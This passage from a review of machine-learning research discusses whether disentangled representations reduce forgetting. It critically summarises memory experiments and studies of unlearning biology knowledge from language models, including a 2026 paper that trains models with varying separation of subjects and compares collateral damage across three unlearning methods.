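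The experiment shows less forgetting, but not that disentanglement caused it. Rawlinson and Kowadlo did not measure how disentangled either memory was, and both memories received the language model's answers about separate properties. The main difference is that the sparse memory changes only a few values at a time, so learning something new rarely disrupts what it learned before. It would have this advantage even if each cell mixed several factors.

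In another test, the agent trained on hawks but not on eagles or falcons, and it still dealt correctly with both. But it had learned to hide from all birds, and the first thing it learns about any object is its broad category, such as "bird", so it could succeed without combining separate properties.

### Removing one subject from a language model

These studies differ in whether they change entanglement deliberately:

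| Study | What the researchers varied | Deliberate change in entanglement? |
|---|---|---|
| Lachapelle and colleagues, simulation | Rotation of the true factors | Yes, and nothing else |
| Fumero and colleagues, artificial pictures | Two penalties | Yes, confirmed with DCI |
| Fumero and colleagues, real data | Penalties and form of training | Intended, but not measured |
| Johnston and Fusi | Number and kind of tasks | Yes, but measured by generalisation itself |
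| Nakhaei and colleagues | Training loss of the encoder | No, only observed |
| Rawlinson and Kowadlo | Type of memory | Intended, but not measured |

None of them does so in a language model. One way to test it there is unlearning, the attempt to remove a chosen body of knowledge from a trained model without damaging the rest. If that knowledge shares much of its structure with the rest, removing it should damage the rest too.

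*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) looked for this link in four existing language models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. It scored how entangled pieces of knowledge were and compared the scores with what the models still output after unlearning. The correlation weakened but persisted under an unlearning method that suppresses knowledge fairly superficially, and it reversed under one that disrupts the representations more deeply. The paper also varied the entanglement scores of the prompts but did not train models with different degrees of entanglement.

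Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, did exactly that. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Their training method treats three kinds of text differently:

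- Biology articles update only the reserved part.
- A random tenth of the other articles pass through the model with the reserved part switched off, so the model learns to manage without it.
- The remaining articles update the whole model as usual.

The six models used this method for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training, and ordinary training before that. Wybitul and colleagues computed an average final-layer vector for each of many passages and measured how far the biology passages lay from the others. By all three of their measures, separation was greater in the models that had used the method for longer, with the largest jump between 40 and 60 percent. These measures concern entanglement in the sense of overlapping classes, with subjects as the classes. They do not show whether individual units or directions carry separate features.

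They then applied three unlearning methods, none of which used any information about the reserved part:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology while training on other subjects.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations for biology text towards random directions and holds the others in place.
- Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on other subjects while pushing the weights away from their original values.

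Stronger unlearning does more damage, so they compared the models at the same rise in biology loss, 0.4, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity of about 49 percent. The table shows how much less damage the more separated models suffered than the ordinary one. Related subjects include medicine and chemistry, which the unlearning methods made no attempt to protect:

| Method | Unrelated subjects | Related subjects |
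|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times less | About 4 times less |
| RMU | About 4 times less | No clear difference |
| WDR | About 1.3 times less, within the margin of error | Slightly less, within the margin of error |

The result for WGA is the most convincing. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so a fourfold reduction in damage matters less there, and the model with 20 percent of the special training did about as well as the most separated ones.

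The data and unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so the difference must come from the models themselves. But the special training changes more than the overlap between subjects, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. It was originally designed to concentrate knowledge in a known part of the network. Biology knowledge stored in a few heads and units might be easier to remove even if its representations overlapped with others as much as before. Only one model was trained for each setting, so the five repetitions of each unlearning run do not show how much the results would vary if the models were trained again.
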